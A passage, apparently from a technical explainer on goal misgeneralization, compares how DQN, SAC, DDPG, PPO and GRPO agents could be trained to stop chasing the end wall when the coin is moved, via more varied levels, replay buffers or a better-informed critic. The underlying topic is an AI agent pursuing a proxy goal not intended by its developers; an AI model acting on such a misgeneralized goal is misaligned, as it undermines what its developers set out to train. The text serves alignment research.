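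Widening the range of training situations should also work across families of methods, because it too changes how much reward each behaviour brings. The minimax-regret proofs don't depend on the learning algorithm, but Langosco's and Abdel Sadek's teams trained only PPO agents in their experiments. An action-value learner might need a different share of informative levels.

How a developer gets informative episodes into the training data depends on the method. DQN and SAC can store a few episodes where the coin has been moved, then train on them repeatedly from a replay buffer. PPO and GRPO discard their data after a few updates at most, so the developer has to keep generating levels where the coin has been moved.

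Improving the critic's inputs has the least predictable effect. During training, a developer could give the critic the coin's location so that it no longer overvalues the end wall. In DDPG or SAC, this could directly change what the actor learns, because the actor follows the critic's gradient. In PPO with λ = 1, a better critic would only reduce noise. GRPO has no critic to correct, and a Q-network can use the coin's location only if it is also available when the agent acts.
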